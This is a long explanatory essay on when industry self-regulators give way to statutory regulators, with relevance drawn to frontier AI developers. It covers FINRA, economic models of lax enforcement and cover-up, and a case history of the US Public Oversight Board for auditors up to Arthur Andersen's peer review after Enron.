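# When industry self-regulation gives way to a state regulator: past cases and frontier AI

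## Self-regulators, statutory regulators and the arrangements between them

A self-regulator is a body that an industry funds and largely governs, and that writes rules for its members and may check and punish them. Many industries have founded one, including stockbroking, auditing, estate agency and chemicals. Some self-regulators have lasted for generations. Others ended after a scandal, when lawmakers gave their work to a statutory regulator, which is a body created by law with legal powers over firms whether or not they consent. American auditors lost their self-regulator in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, while American stockbrokers have kept theirs despite many scandals.

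The long-standing question of what separates the two outcomes now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They work largely under safety commitments they wrote themselves.

In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the legal and economic literature, Anthony Ogus (1997) takes the term to mean a collective constraint that does not come directly from government. The firms in a trade hold one another to conduct that the market alone would not produce. A car maker that tests its own brakes is not regulating itself in the sense lawyers use, because the constraint is not collective.

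### What a self-regulator does

Regulators do five jobs: they write rules, admit members, check on them, punish them, and collect confidential information that firms would not give to each other. An American brokerage firm is subject to all five. Its self-regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body with more than 3,250 member firms (FINRA, *serving investors and members*, 2024). FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets.

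A new brokerage must join FINRA before it can trade, because brokers have no other registration open to them, as Mark Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA must approve the firm's application, and the people who will sell securities have to pass its exams. The firm must then follow FINRA's rules on how to treat customers, supervise employees and keep records, among much else. FINRA writes those rules with feedback from 13 advisory committees, and the SEC reviews and approves them, generally after a period of public comment.

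Examiners then visit the firm within a year, and FINRA or the SEC examines it at least once every four years after that, according to *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?* by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook. Between examinations, FINRA monitors trading for signs of manipulation. If the firm has steered retired customers into unsuitable funds to earn commission, FINRA can fine it, make it pay the customers back, suspend it or permanently bar it from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

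The fifth job, which is easier to miss, is passing on lessons from one firm to another. The firm and its rivals file financial reports and open their books to the examiners, but none of them would give that material to a competitor. FINRA can use what it learns from thousands of firms in the checklists, templates and report cards it gives members, so a firm can learn from a rival's mistake without seeing the rival's files.

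Many bodies do only some of this. An industry forum, for example, lets competing firms share information and agree on practices but has no power to punish them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023.

### From industry forum to state agency

Two kinds of self-regulator fall between the forum and the state agency. An ordinary self-regulator depends on its members' agreement. A supervised self-regulator, such as FINRA, is overseen by a government agency that approves its rules and penalties or can overrule them.

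| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints the board | Who can punish | Can a firm leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Member firms | Member firms | Nobody | Yes |
| Self-regulator | Member firms | Member firms, sometimes with seats for outsiders | The body itself, up to expulsion | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Supervised self-regulator | Member firms | Firms elect some members and the board picks others, under by-laws the agency approves | The body, with appeal to the agency; the agency can also act | Only by giving up the business, where the law requires membership |
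| Statutory regulator | Taxpayers, or a levy on firms | The government | The regulator, with appeal to the courts | Only by giving up the business or moving out of reach |

The last column matters because a body that firms may leave has power only over those that want to stay. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, notes that a self-regulatory body could bind its members but not a provider that stayed out, a company running a model on its own machines, or someone adapting a model whose parameters are free to download.

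Industry funding does not by itself show that a body is a self-regulator, because statutory regulators can be funded by industry too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, charges the firms it oversees.

The makeup of a regulator's board can blur the line between self-regulation and statutory regulation. FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public members with no material business ties to brokers, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. Firms elect seven of the industry members. The board fills the remaining governors' seats, including all the public ones, from names put forward by its own nominating committee. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, argued that FINRA's predecessors were true self-regulators and that FINRA is not. FINRA has now asked the SEC to allow a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or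 two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq stock market in 2006 removed some of the conflicts of interest behind the public-majority rules, and that professional staff control enforcement. Public comment closed on December 4, 2026, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* list.

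This table also simplifies the arrangements somewhat by making them appear to fall on a single scale. Ogus uses two scales, one for how far a body is from government and one for the legal force of its rules. Rules can be purely voluntary, carry a penalty such as ostracism, apply unless a firm shows that its own method works as well, or bind outright. The European Union's AI Act is hard to place on either scale. Public authorities enforce it, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the law relies unusually heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to make its broad duties concrete, and that industry has a large part in shaping both.

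A state can also take over one of a self-regulator's jobs and leave it the others. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take charge of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trade database that 29 exchanges and associations are responsible for. The industry now funds the database, but Congress would fund it under the plan, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

### Why industries and governments choose self-regulation

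Ogus treats the government's choice as a problem of delegation, in which a legislature has decided that an activity needs rules and must choose who can write and enforce them most cheaply. Self-regulation has several advantages here. People in the trade already know its practices, and firms may deal more openly with a body they trust, so checking on them costs less. Informal rules are also quicker to change, and the trade pays for the regulation.

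Congress reasoned in much the same way about stockbrokers. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the system, quotes lawmakers who in 1938 feared that regulation by government alone would require far more staff, offices and money and lead to "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law". The SEC adds that a self-regulator can set a higher standard than the law by punishing conduct that is unfair but legal. Thomas reports that minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while a full rewrite often takes a few months.

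Firms have their own reasons to want self-regulation. According to the SEC, securities firms preferred supervision by their peers to heavier supervision by government. Firms may also need protection from each other, because where customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one firm's cheating damages every firm's reputation. Honest firms therefore gain by policing the trade. Thomas adds that rivals who agree on standards among themselves can break competition law, and that FINRA's statutory role shields its members from that risk.

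Some of these claims come from interested parties. FINRA lists expertise, speed and savings to taxpayers among its advantages, and Cook, who runs it, adds that industry funding is steadier. According to Ogus, governments also have a less flattering motive, since politicians can take credit for protecting consumers while the scheme's costs appear in no public accounts.

The usual objection to self-regulation is capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". Firms already hold the seats on a self-regulatory body, so they don't have to lobby it as they would an ordinary agency.

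Capture can make rules too strict or too lax. They are too strict when members use them to keep newcomers out or ban advertising, which keeps prices high. Ogus collects studies that found excess earnings from such rules among eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists. The results for architects and other medical professions were less conclusive, partly because it is hard to tell excess profit from fair pay for long training. Lax rules matter more for scandals. The SEC warned of inadequate rules and timid enforcement, especially where a self-regulator depends on a few big members. In 2003, a single firm accounted for about 47% of the transaction charges at one small exchange, the NSX.

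Self-regulators seem to do better when a government agency is watching them. An SEC study of 1961–63 concluded that they naturally protect their members and falter without "pointed stimuli" from a vigilant agency. Ogus reports that self-regulators in advertising and commodity exchanges became tough only when they saw a threat that the state would step in. When that threat has a legal basis, it is called a backstop power, meaning a government agency's power to act if the self-regulator does not. Ogus has doubts about this power, because taking over is expensive and a self-regulator that knows this may not believe the threat.

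### Legitimacy

A self-regulator also needs legitimacy, which is the belief among the public, lawmakers and its members that it has the right to do its job and does it properly. Because legitimacy depends on what people think, a lawful body can have very little of it. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three reasons people may accept an organisation: it serves their interests, they morally approve of it, or they take it for granted.

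The legal scholar Julia Black writes in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) that, unlike a state agency, a private regulator often cannot fall back on the law when firms dislike it, so it has to give them some other reason to change what they do. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of practice, has no legal basis, but Black notes that a number of firms in the industry regard it as legitimate.

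For an industry's own regulator, the belief can come from results, fair procedure or independence. Results means that the body knows its subject and prevents harm. Fair procedure means that it treats like cases alike, keeps its penalties in proportion and follows its own written rules. Independence means that the people who judge owe nothing to the people they judge. Black has headings for the first two but not for independence, though it recurs in her examples. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting rules, had ample expertise, but European and American authorities still demanded a new monitoring body to strengthen oversight in the public interest, as a condition of their support.

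Independence is harder for a self-regulator to achieve than good results or sound procedure. It can match a state agency on those two, and perhaps do better, but even a competent self-regulator is funded by its members and has them on its board.

Black also cites an earlier ranking of how long different kinds of acceptance last. Acceptance based on self-interest is the least durable, moral approval lasts longer, and being taken for granted lasts longest. Different audiences can accept the same body for different reasons. Timber suppliers may back the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, because certified wood sells, while shoppers back it because they approve of its aims. These differences are a bigger problem for a self-regulator, because the light oversight that pleases its members is what outsiders hold against it after a scandal. It could then keep its members' confidence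 but lose that of the lawmakers who decide its future. That is an inference from Black's analysis, which doesn't measure how quickly regulators lose legitimacy.

### What can happen after a scandal

A self-regulator has collapsed when it can no longer do its main work because members, lawmakers or the public have withdrawn their support. A takeover is the replacement of its main functions by a statutory regulator, or by a new body under one. The two often arrive together, but a state can take over a body that still works, and a body can collapse without anyone taking over. After a scandal there are five possible outcomes:

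- Abolition: the state closes the body, and a statutory regulator starts afresh.
- Absorption: the statutory regulator takes in the old body's staff, rules and records, so that some of the same people may do the same work with new powers.
- Survival under a supervisor: the body keeps its job and an agency gains or tightens control. FINRA's predecessor came through a 1996 SEC case this way, by accepting 14 undertakings that included seats for the public.
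- Replacement by another self-regulator: American dealers who traded outside the exchanges formed a committee in 1933 to repair their reputation after the crash. A voluntary association succeeded it in 1936. After experience with both, the SEC and leaders of the trade agreed that such a body needed legal status, and in 1938 Congress made that possible.
- Disappearance with no successor: members stop paying or stop turning up, and nobody takes on the work.

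Abolition and absorption are both takeovers, and a single case can involve both. How much of the self-regulator survives depends partly on whether anyone plans a handover, meaning an orderly transfer of its rules, staff, records and duties to its successor.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic models predict what a self-regulator would do under stated assumptions, such as that its members care only about profit. They can show that lax enforcement would be rational for the members, but not how often it happens.

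Case histories draw on inquiry reports, statutes and records from the time, and they give the order of events and the reasons people offered. But an inquiry that recommends abolishing a self-regulator has some reason to dwell on its failures, and cases that all end in a state takeover cannot show which of their features mattered. Comparing them with scandals that a self-regulator survived helps, because a feature present in both cannot explain the takeover by itself.

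Large-sample studies compare many firms before and after a change of regulator, and can estimate whether conduct improved. The new regulator's effect is hard to isolate, however, because the scandal, the new law and widespread alarm among firms tend to come within the same year or two. All these methods are most likely to miss cases in which a self-regulator faded away, because there is no inquiry and no successor to keep its files.

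## Economic models of lax enforcement by self-regulators

Economists have used models in which a self-regulator cares only about its members' profits to work out how often it would check its members and whether it would publish what it found. The assumption is too harsh for most real self-regulators. The answers depend heavily on outsiders, such as a government that might step in or customers who might leave.

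### Checking just enough to keep the government out

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, model the policing of fraud among brokers and other agents who handle customers' money. Only the agent sees whether a customer's investment turned out well or badly, so a dishonest agent can report a good result as bad and keep the difference. Punishment deters this only if somebody investigates bad reports often enough to catch liars. The customer can also offer a success fee, a share of any good result that is large enough to make lying not worth the risk. The less often anyone investigates, the larger the fee has to be.

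The self-regulator moves first and chooses what share of bad reports to investigate. The government sees that choice and decides whether to add its own investigations, which cost more because the government knows the trade less well. Customers then work out the fee they would have to pay and either invest or put their money elsewhere. The self-regulator wants its members to earn as much as possible, and the government wants the same for customers.

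Without outside oversight, the self-regulator investigates too rarely. Although its members compete with one another, infrequent investigations raise the fee for every customer, much as price-fixing would. The self-regulator still investigates sometimes, because very high fees would drive too many customers away.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numbers to the model so that volunteers can play it as a game. In their main version, an investment yields 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so an agent who lies about a good result can steal 180. An investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and the government 40. Customers' other options are worth from 5 to 105. With these numbers, the fee that keeps an agent honest is 180 × (1 − p)², where p is the share of reports of a bad result that either regulator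 investigates. The table shows what happens when the government is not involved.

| Share of bad reports the self-regulator investigates | Fee that keeps agents honest | Share of customers who invest | Members' points | Customers' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, members do best when the self-regulator investigates 32%, so it would choose that rate. If there is a government and the self-regulator investigates only 32%, the government can raise the customers' score from 7 to 9 by investigating another 32% itself. The cost of those investigations cuts the members' score to 10. If the self-regulator investigates 67% from the start, extra government investigations would only lower the customers' score, so the government does none and the members get 11.

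So the self-regulator chooses a checking rate of 67%, which DeMarzo and colleagues describe as "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement". The government never uses its backstop power to investigate, but the existence of that power has doubled the rate of checking.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the game with 168 people in Prague, who played ten rounds as either the self-regulator or the government. By the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with 11% expected from random choices. Players in the government role nearly always found their best reply, while those in the self-regulator role made more mistakes because they had to think a move ahead. The players could see every payoff, though, whereas a real self-regulator has to guess how lawmakers would react.

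The model also assumes that the government can see how hard the self-regulator is checking before it decides what to do. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, drops this generous assumption. With the numbers above, a body that promised to investigate 67% of bad reports and investigated only 32% would score 17 instead of 11 for as long as the government believed it. A government that cannot verify the promise has no reason to rely on it, so it does all the checking itself, at greater cost, and the self-regulator does none. To fix this, an agency has to verify that the self-regulator does what it announced, and punish it if it doesn't, but the agency need not inspect the members.

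### Hiding what the checks find

A self-regulator can also check its members diligently but not disclose the results. Javier Núñez Errázuriz, an economist at the University of Chile, modelled this choice in *A model of self-regulation* (2001) and *Can self regulation work?* (2007). In his analysis, customers cannot judge quality even after buying, as is often the case with legal advice.

Only the self-regulator knows how costly it finds vigilance. It decides how closely to watch its members, who cheat less when it watches them more closely. When it catches a member cheating, it either exposes the fraud or hides it. The public sees only whether it exposes a fraud, and has to guess from that whether it is vigilant or lax.

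When a self-regulatory body exposes a fraud, the public cannot easily tell whether the body is vigilant or lax. A vigilant body catches a larger share of the cheats but has fewer to catch. Suppose the public initially thinks the body is equally likely to be either. If vigilant bodies find a fraud in 80% of years and lax ones in 20%, an exposure should raise the public's belief that the body is vigilant from 50% to 80%, so the body gains by publishing. If the two figures are swapped, an exposure cuts that belief to 20%, and either kind of body would hide the fraud. Since catching cheats then brings no benefit, the body stops looking for them, and members cheat as much as they like.

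Cover-up in these models therefore depends on whether the public takes one exposed fraud as a sign of many more. Even where exposure would improve the self-regulator's standing, the 2007 paper finds that a member caught committing fraud can bribe it to stay silent. Even with bribery, there is closer monitoring and less fraud than with no self-regulator. But in *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, a related model, the likelier outcome has more fraud than if bribery were impossible.

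Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, ran a simplified version with 204 students in Chile. In the main sessions, students playing the self-regulator disclosed 88% of the poor service they found when everyone knew that vigilant bodies find more of it, and 35% when everyone knew that lax bodies find more. Other groups did not know which bodies find more, a situation closer to real life. In their first six rounds, the self-regulators disclosed about 75% of cases, but half of the students playing the public took a disclosure as a sign of vigilance and most of the rest took it as a sign of laxity. Lima and Núñez conclude that reputation alone probably gives real self-regulators a weak and confusing reason to be honest.

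Customers may not bother with such inferences and may simply leave when a fraud comes out. Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, works through this case, with the self-regulator and its customers dealing with each other year after year. The self-regulator never exposes a fraud voluntarily, because exposure always costs it customers. It may still be vigilant, so as to have fewer secrets that could leak. If customers who leave never return, vigilance pays when

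C < G × dq(L − V) / (1 − d + dqL)

Here C is the yearly cost of vigilance, and G is the yearly income the body loses once customers leave. d is the weight it puts on next year's money relative to this year's, and q is the chance that a fraud it has found leaks out. L and V are the yearly chances that a lax body and a vigilant one find a fraud. Take G = 10, d = 0.9, L = 0.6 and V = 0.2. If half of the hidden frauds leak (q = 0.5), vigilance is worth its cost as long as C is no more than about 4.9. If one in twenty leaks (q = 0.05), that limit falls to about 1.4.

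The formula also implies, perversely, that if closer watching would turn up more fraud (V larger than L), the body does best not to look for fraud at all, since it cannot leak what it has not found. In the reputation models, by contrast, disclosure is worthwhile only if a vigilant body finds more fraud than a lax one.

State inspection helps here, but its effect depends on what is inspected. An inspector who reads the self-regulator's files raises q, the chance that a hidden fraud comes out. That makes the self-regulator more vigilant wherever vigilance leaves fewer frauds to find. Núñez Errázuriz points out that the self-regulator would want such an inspector, because customers have no reason to believe its promise to publish. Inspecting the members directly reduces fraud if the self-regulator was doing nothing, but a self-regulator that was already vigilant might ease off.

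### Heading off a law

Pressure can also come from the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that pollute and consumers who would like a law against it, but for whom organising a campaign takes money and effort. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign. If they do, both sides try to influence how strict the law will be.

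As a hypothetical example, suppose a law would cut pollution by 60 units, each unit cut is worth 1 to consumers, and campaigning for the law would cost them 25. If firms do nothing, the campaign is worth it. If firms voluntarily cut 36 units, the law would add only 24, so consumers don't campaign, and firms have made only 60% of the cuts the law would have required. If a campaign cost only 10, firms would have to cut slightly more than 50 units to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues also report evidence of this pattern in releases of toxic chemicals, which fell where membership of conservation groups rose.

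Consumers in this model judge the firms' efforts correctly, but real people may settle for less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (*American Political Science Review*) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. This matters for the DeMarzo model too, because an industry that can calm lawmakers with a modest programme lowers the threat of government regulation without having to check its members more strictly.

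### Why one firm's failure discredits the others

Outsiders find it hard to tell an industry's firms apart, so they are reassured only if all of them behave well. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as built up from its members' reputations. Outsiders observe each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by the group's past. A careless firm's failure therefore makes outsiders suspect careful firms too, and each firm gains less from being careful. A group's bad reputation can also persist after the members who caused it have left.

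Sharing a self-regulator probably makes this worse. If a firm fails after passing the body's checks, customers can infer less from every other firm's pass.

Self-regulation can also harm customers even when nothing has gone wrong. In the model in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), customers can discipline an agent by penalising a poor record, which is crude because bad luck looks like fraud. A self-regulator's investigations are more accurate because they punish only actual fraud. But the threat of investigation can crowd out the penalties that customers would have imposed, leaving the agents better off and the customers worse off.

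### A worked example with ten firms

The models of enforcement above mostly treat an industry as a single unit. An example with invented figures separates the group's interests from those of each firm. Ten firms each save 5 a year when their self-regulator checks them laxly. If the state takes over, each firm loses 60 in total, including the savings it can no longer make.

Together the firms save 50 a year from lax enforcement and would lose 600 in a takeover. A self-regulator that faithfully serves its members will therefore be lax as long as this raises the yearly chance of a takeover by less than 50/600, or about 8.3 percentage points.

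Now suppose that laxity by all ten firms would raise the yearly chance of takeover by 20 points, so they agree on strict checks, but one firm quietly ignores them. That firm alone raises the chance by 2 points. It loses 2% of 60, or 1.2, but saves 5, so it gains 3.8. The ten firms together lose 2% of 600, or 12. If all ten reason the same way, the chance rises by the full 20 points and each firm loses 12 to save 5.

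So even the members benefit if the self-regulator makes the expected penalty for shirking more than 3.8. If its examiners catch one shirker in four, the fine must be more than 15.2. An industry forum can't impose such a penalty, and an ordinary self-regulator can impose it only on firms that mind being expelled.

The example also shows that enforcement can be lax either because a body's members want it that way or because the body can't control them. A more credible threat from the state will fix the first problem but does much less about the second. Even if one firm's shirking added 4 points to the chance of takeover instead of 2, the firm would save 5 and lose only 2.4.

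### What the models predict over time

The extra chance of takeover is the product of several probabilities. Suppose lax checks cause one additional serious failure every five years, half of these failures come to light, and the government acts on half of those. Laxity then adds 5 percentage points a year (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is under the threshold, so the members stay lax. If the government would instead act on 90% of the failures that come to light, laxity adds 9 points and the members want strict checks, even though nothing about the firms or their customers has changed.

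Enforcement should therefore follow the credibility of the state's threat, tightening when lawmakers start drafting a bill and loosening when they lose interest. The advertising and commodity-exchange bodies that Ogus describes fit this pattern. In the DeMarzo model the effect is more gradual. When Van Koten and Ortmann raise the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the share of bad reports that the government would investigate falls from 67% to 54%, and the self-regulator only has to match the lower share.

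When a self-regulator hides its members' failures, the hidden cases accumulate. None of these models accounts for this, but the ten-firm example can be extended to include it. Suppose each hidden failure independently has a 10% chance of leaking in any year, and any leak brings a state takeover. The yearly chance of takeover is then 10% with one hidden failure, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Because outsiders see a clean record until one case leaks and an inquiry finds the rest, the collapse looks sudden to them, even though the body may have been failing for a decade.

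The stock of hidden failures also weakens the members' reasons to reform, because firms that expect to lose their self-regulator anyway have less reason to protect it. If there are no hidden failures, adding one raises the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points, which is above the threshold of 8.3, so the members prefer strict checks. If there are already two, a third adds only 8.1 points, so they prefer lax checks. This calculation covers only one year. A hidden failure can also leak in later years, and members who took that into account would stay strict for longer.

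### Where the assumptions may fail

These results depend on a government that can act. In the DeMarzo model, the government has investigators ready and wants what customers want. A real government may have nobody who understands the trade, or may first have to pass a law, which can take years and may fail. Ogus's doubt about backstop powers applies here. If the members don't believe in the threat, the self-regulator in the table goes back to investigating 32%. The same happens if the government has plenty of staff but is itself captured.

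Self-regulators also gain from vigilance only if failures can become public. In the formula for the repeated game, the value of vigilance approaches zero as the chance of a leak does, however angry customers would be if they knew. Journalists, whistleblowers and inspectors with access to the files therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty. Harm that takes many years to appear, or that nobody can trace to a particular firm, would weaken the incentive to be vigilant in the same way.

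The assumption that members fear a takeover is the least secure, because a new regulator doesn't cost every firm the same. Suppose one large firm among the ten would pay 20 for the extra paperwork but gain customers worth 35 from smaller rivals that the paperwork drove out. A takeover would leave this firm 15 better off, so the threat gives it no reason to support strict checks, and each additional percentage point on the chance of takeover is worth 0.15 to it. It may lobby for a statutory regulator even while the self-regulator is working well, so a takeover could come without any scandal. The small firms, which have the most to lose, would be left to defend the self-regulator, and to pay for it if the large firm left.

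Firms may also want a regulator to protect their reputation. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, start from professional associations' frequent complaint that groups offering a similar but worse service damage their reputation and need regulating. If Tirole is right about collective reputation, that complaint may be sincere. Lobbying looks much the same whether a firm wants to protect its reputation or burden its rivals, so the rules it asks for are a better clue to its motive. A firm that mainly wants to burden its rivals will favour large fixed costs, such as an expensive licence, which it can spread over more customers than a small competitor can. A firm worried about its reputation has more reason to ask for frequent checks on the firms most likely to fail, even if it is one of them.

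## Case history: American auditors and the end of the Public Oversight Board

Public companies in the United States have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on an outside accountant, the auditor, to check the figures. From 1977 to 2002 the audit firms policed one another, overseen by a small private body, the Public Oversight Board, which the firms paid for through their professional association. The Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself, and that July Congress created a new regulator for auditors.

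### A scheme to head off a law

The threat from Congress followed a run of scandals in the 1970s. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy was the largest since the 1930s, and Senate hearings revealed that American companies had paid bribes abroad and hidden them from their auditors. In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the federal government should regulate auditors. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had responded with its own scheme "as an alternative to legislation". Congress accepted it. This resembles Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which firms do enough voluntarily that campaigning for a law is not worth the trouble.

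Firms that audited public companies joined a branch of the AICPA called the SEC Practice Section. By 2001 it had about 1,200 members, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Every three years each member hired another accounting firm to examine it, which was called peer review. The reviewers looked at a sample of audits to test whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and its staff followed it. They then issued an unmodified (clean) report, a modified report with reservations, or an adverse report. An AICPA committee considered each report and put it in a public file. A clean report covered the firm's system and gave no assurance about any single audit.

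Several other bodies shared the rest of the work.

| Job | Who did it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing auditing standards | The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board | Eight of its 15 members came from the eight largest firms |
| Checking firms | Other member firms | Reviewers skipped audits that were the subject of a lawsuit |
| Looking into alleged audit failures | An inquiry committee of the Practice Section | It rarely saw the working papers and did not meet the people who had done the audit |
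| Punishing individual accountants | The AICPA's ethics division | It could take away only AICPA membership |
| Watching the others | The Public Oversight Board | It depended on members' dues and could not punish anyone |

The Board had five members, most of them well-known people from government and business. Its staff checked at least some of the papers from every peer review and attended some reviews in person. The SEC could also read the files under a 1982 agreement, but the AICPA did not need the SEC's approval to discipline a member.

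John Burton, who was the SEC's chief accountant when the AICPA set up the scheme, told Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time board could replace a regulator with legal powers. Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, warned that the Board would be effective only if nobody impeded its work.

### Clean reports for large firms

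Bowsher believed that peer review had brought major improvements at both large and small firms in its early days. By the end, though, large firms nearly always passed. The Board's final report gives results for eight of the larger firms over its last two review years. Only one, the mid-sized McGladrey & Pullen, received a modified report, and four of the eight had only a shorter review of the design of their controls.

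PricewaterhouseCoopers passed its peer review in 2000, although the SEC had announced in January that an internal investigation at the firm had found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, of varying seriousness. These rules bar partners from owning shares in companies whose audits they work on, for example. Peer review continued after 2002 in a different form, and the trade site Going Concern later reported that Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms ever to receive a grade of "pass with deficiency".

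Reviewers did find serious problems at the large firms, so good auditing alone probably does not explain their long run of passes. CNN (2002), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that SEC staff had found major mistakes in peer reviews of the five largest firms, and that the final assessments often ignored them. When PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed KPMG, it found many violations of auditing standards. According to *CFO* magazine, a letter about that review reportedly described the results as the worst for a large firm in 15 years. These reports suggest that the system was weaker at publishing faults than at finding them. Núñez Errázuriz modelled the choice of whether to publish.

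Reviewers had reasons to be lenient, since the firm under review hired them and was also their competitor. The law professor Joel Seligman told the Senate that a reviewer would be tempted to go easy on a firm for fear of harsh treatment in return. In 2000 a panel of experts, which the Board had appointed at the SEC's request, recommended that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client. The AICPA refused, on the ground that its own committee ran the programme.

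Some firms faced harsher treatment. In the year to June 2001, the AICPA's committee ordered 19 firms to have an outside consultant check financial statements before release, or to take a similar step. In December 2001 the Practice Section expelled a firm that had received an adverse report on its 1999 review and then failed to make the changes it had promised.

### Little power to punish

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, examined the disciplinary system shortly before it ended. According to its report *The Accounting Profession* (2002), the AICPA could not force anyone to hand over documents or testify, and its heaviest penalty was to end a person's membership. Only the state boards of accountancy could take away an accountant's licence.

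The AICPA also had no legal way to keep its investigation files confidential. If an accountant explained a failed audit to the ethics division, investors who were suing could try to obtain that explanation and use it in court. The division therefore waited for lawsuits and official investigations to end, generally for two to three years, before starting its own inquiry. Past inquiries had taken another 18 months on average. The division told GAO that it would not have to wait if the law protected its files.

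Dave Cotton, who sat on an AICPA ethics subcommittee, wrote in the *Washington Post* in January 2002 that the accountants with the worst lapses could often keep practising for ten years or more. He said the AICPA expelled five to ten people a year and more often ordered offenders to take classes.

From January 2001 the Practice Section tried to close this gap. When its inquiry committee referred a case to the ethics division, the firm had to dismiss the partner, take the partner off audits of public companies, or put the partner under extra supervision. In the rule's first 15 months, the committee closed 23 cases, and the rule applied to three of them. Partners could also avoid the rule by moving to a firm outside the Practice Section.

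The committee's summary of 177 closed cases lists 65 with signs of management fraud. In 34 of those, the committee questioned whether the auditors had done adequate work.

### The dispute of 2000

In December 1999 Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, asked the Board to conduct special reviews of whether audit firms were following the independence rules, and the Board agreed. When the PricewaterhouseCoopers figures came out two weeks later, people wondered whether the other large firms had the same problem. But on May 3, 2000, the Practice Section told the Board that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, called this "a significant setback to self-regulation and independent oversight". Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, said it was the worst incident in his 17 years on the Board.

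In June the five largest firms agreed with the SEC that the Board should do more limited reviews. The Board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still had not received them by mid-January 2002. It also could not get the firms to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it never carried out the reviews.

Over the same period, the Board was negotiating a charter to make itself more independent. The expert panel had recommended that the Board set its own budget and that the profession be required to pay it. The charter that took effect in February 2001 instead capped the budget at $5.2 million a year, though the Board could ask for more. GAO calculated that the cap was over 50% above the Board's regular spending, but that the 2000 budget, including one-off items such as special studies, had been only about $700,000 below it. The cap therefore left ample room for routine work but much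 less for special investigations, which the firms had just refused to fund.

It probably mattered that few people expected Congress to act. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a self-regulator is strict because the government might step in. The Board later wrote that in August 2000 neither it nor the panel had thought Congress likely to approve a statutory regulator. The following month, *The Public Oversight Board* (2000), an article in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, argued for keeping the Board free of statutory controls. The threat of congressional action that had led to the scheme in 1977 had faded, and the firms could block an inquiry at little apparent risk.

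### From Enron to the Board's exit

In November 2001 Deloitte & Touche was about to finish a peer review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Enron announced that it would restate its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Deloitte extended its review to a sample of audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron. It also checked Andersen's policies on the kinds of transactions involved in the restatement. But it did not examine the Enron audits, because investors were suing over them.

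Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. On January 3, 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that Andersen had passed a review by Deloitte that covered 240 audits. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists the shortcomings Deloitte found in how Andersen documented its work on some audits, how it communicated with clients' audit committees, and the letters it obtained from clients' managers. The Board's staff had spent about 700 hours watching the review and agreed with the clean report. Everyone had followed the written procedure, but outsiders saw one large firm vouching for another a month after what was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history.

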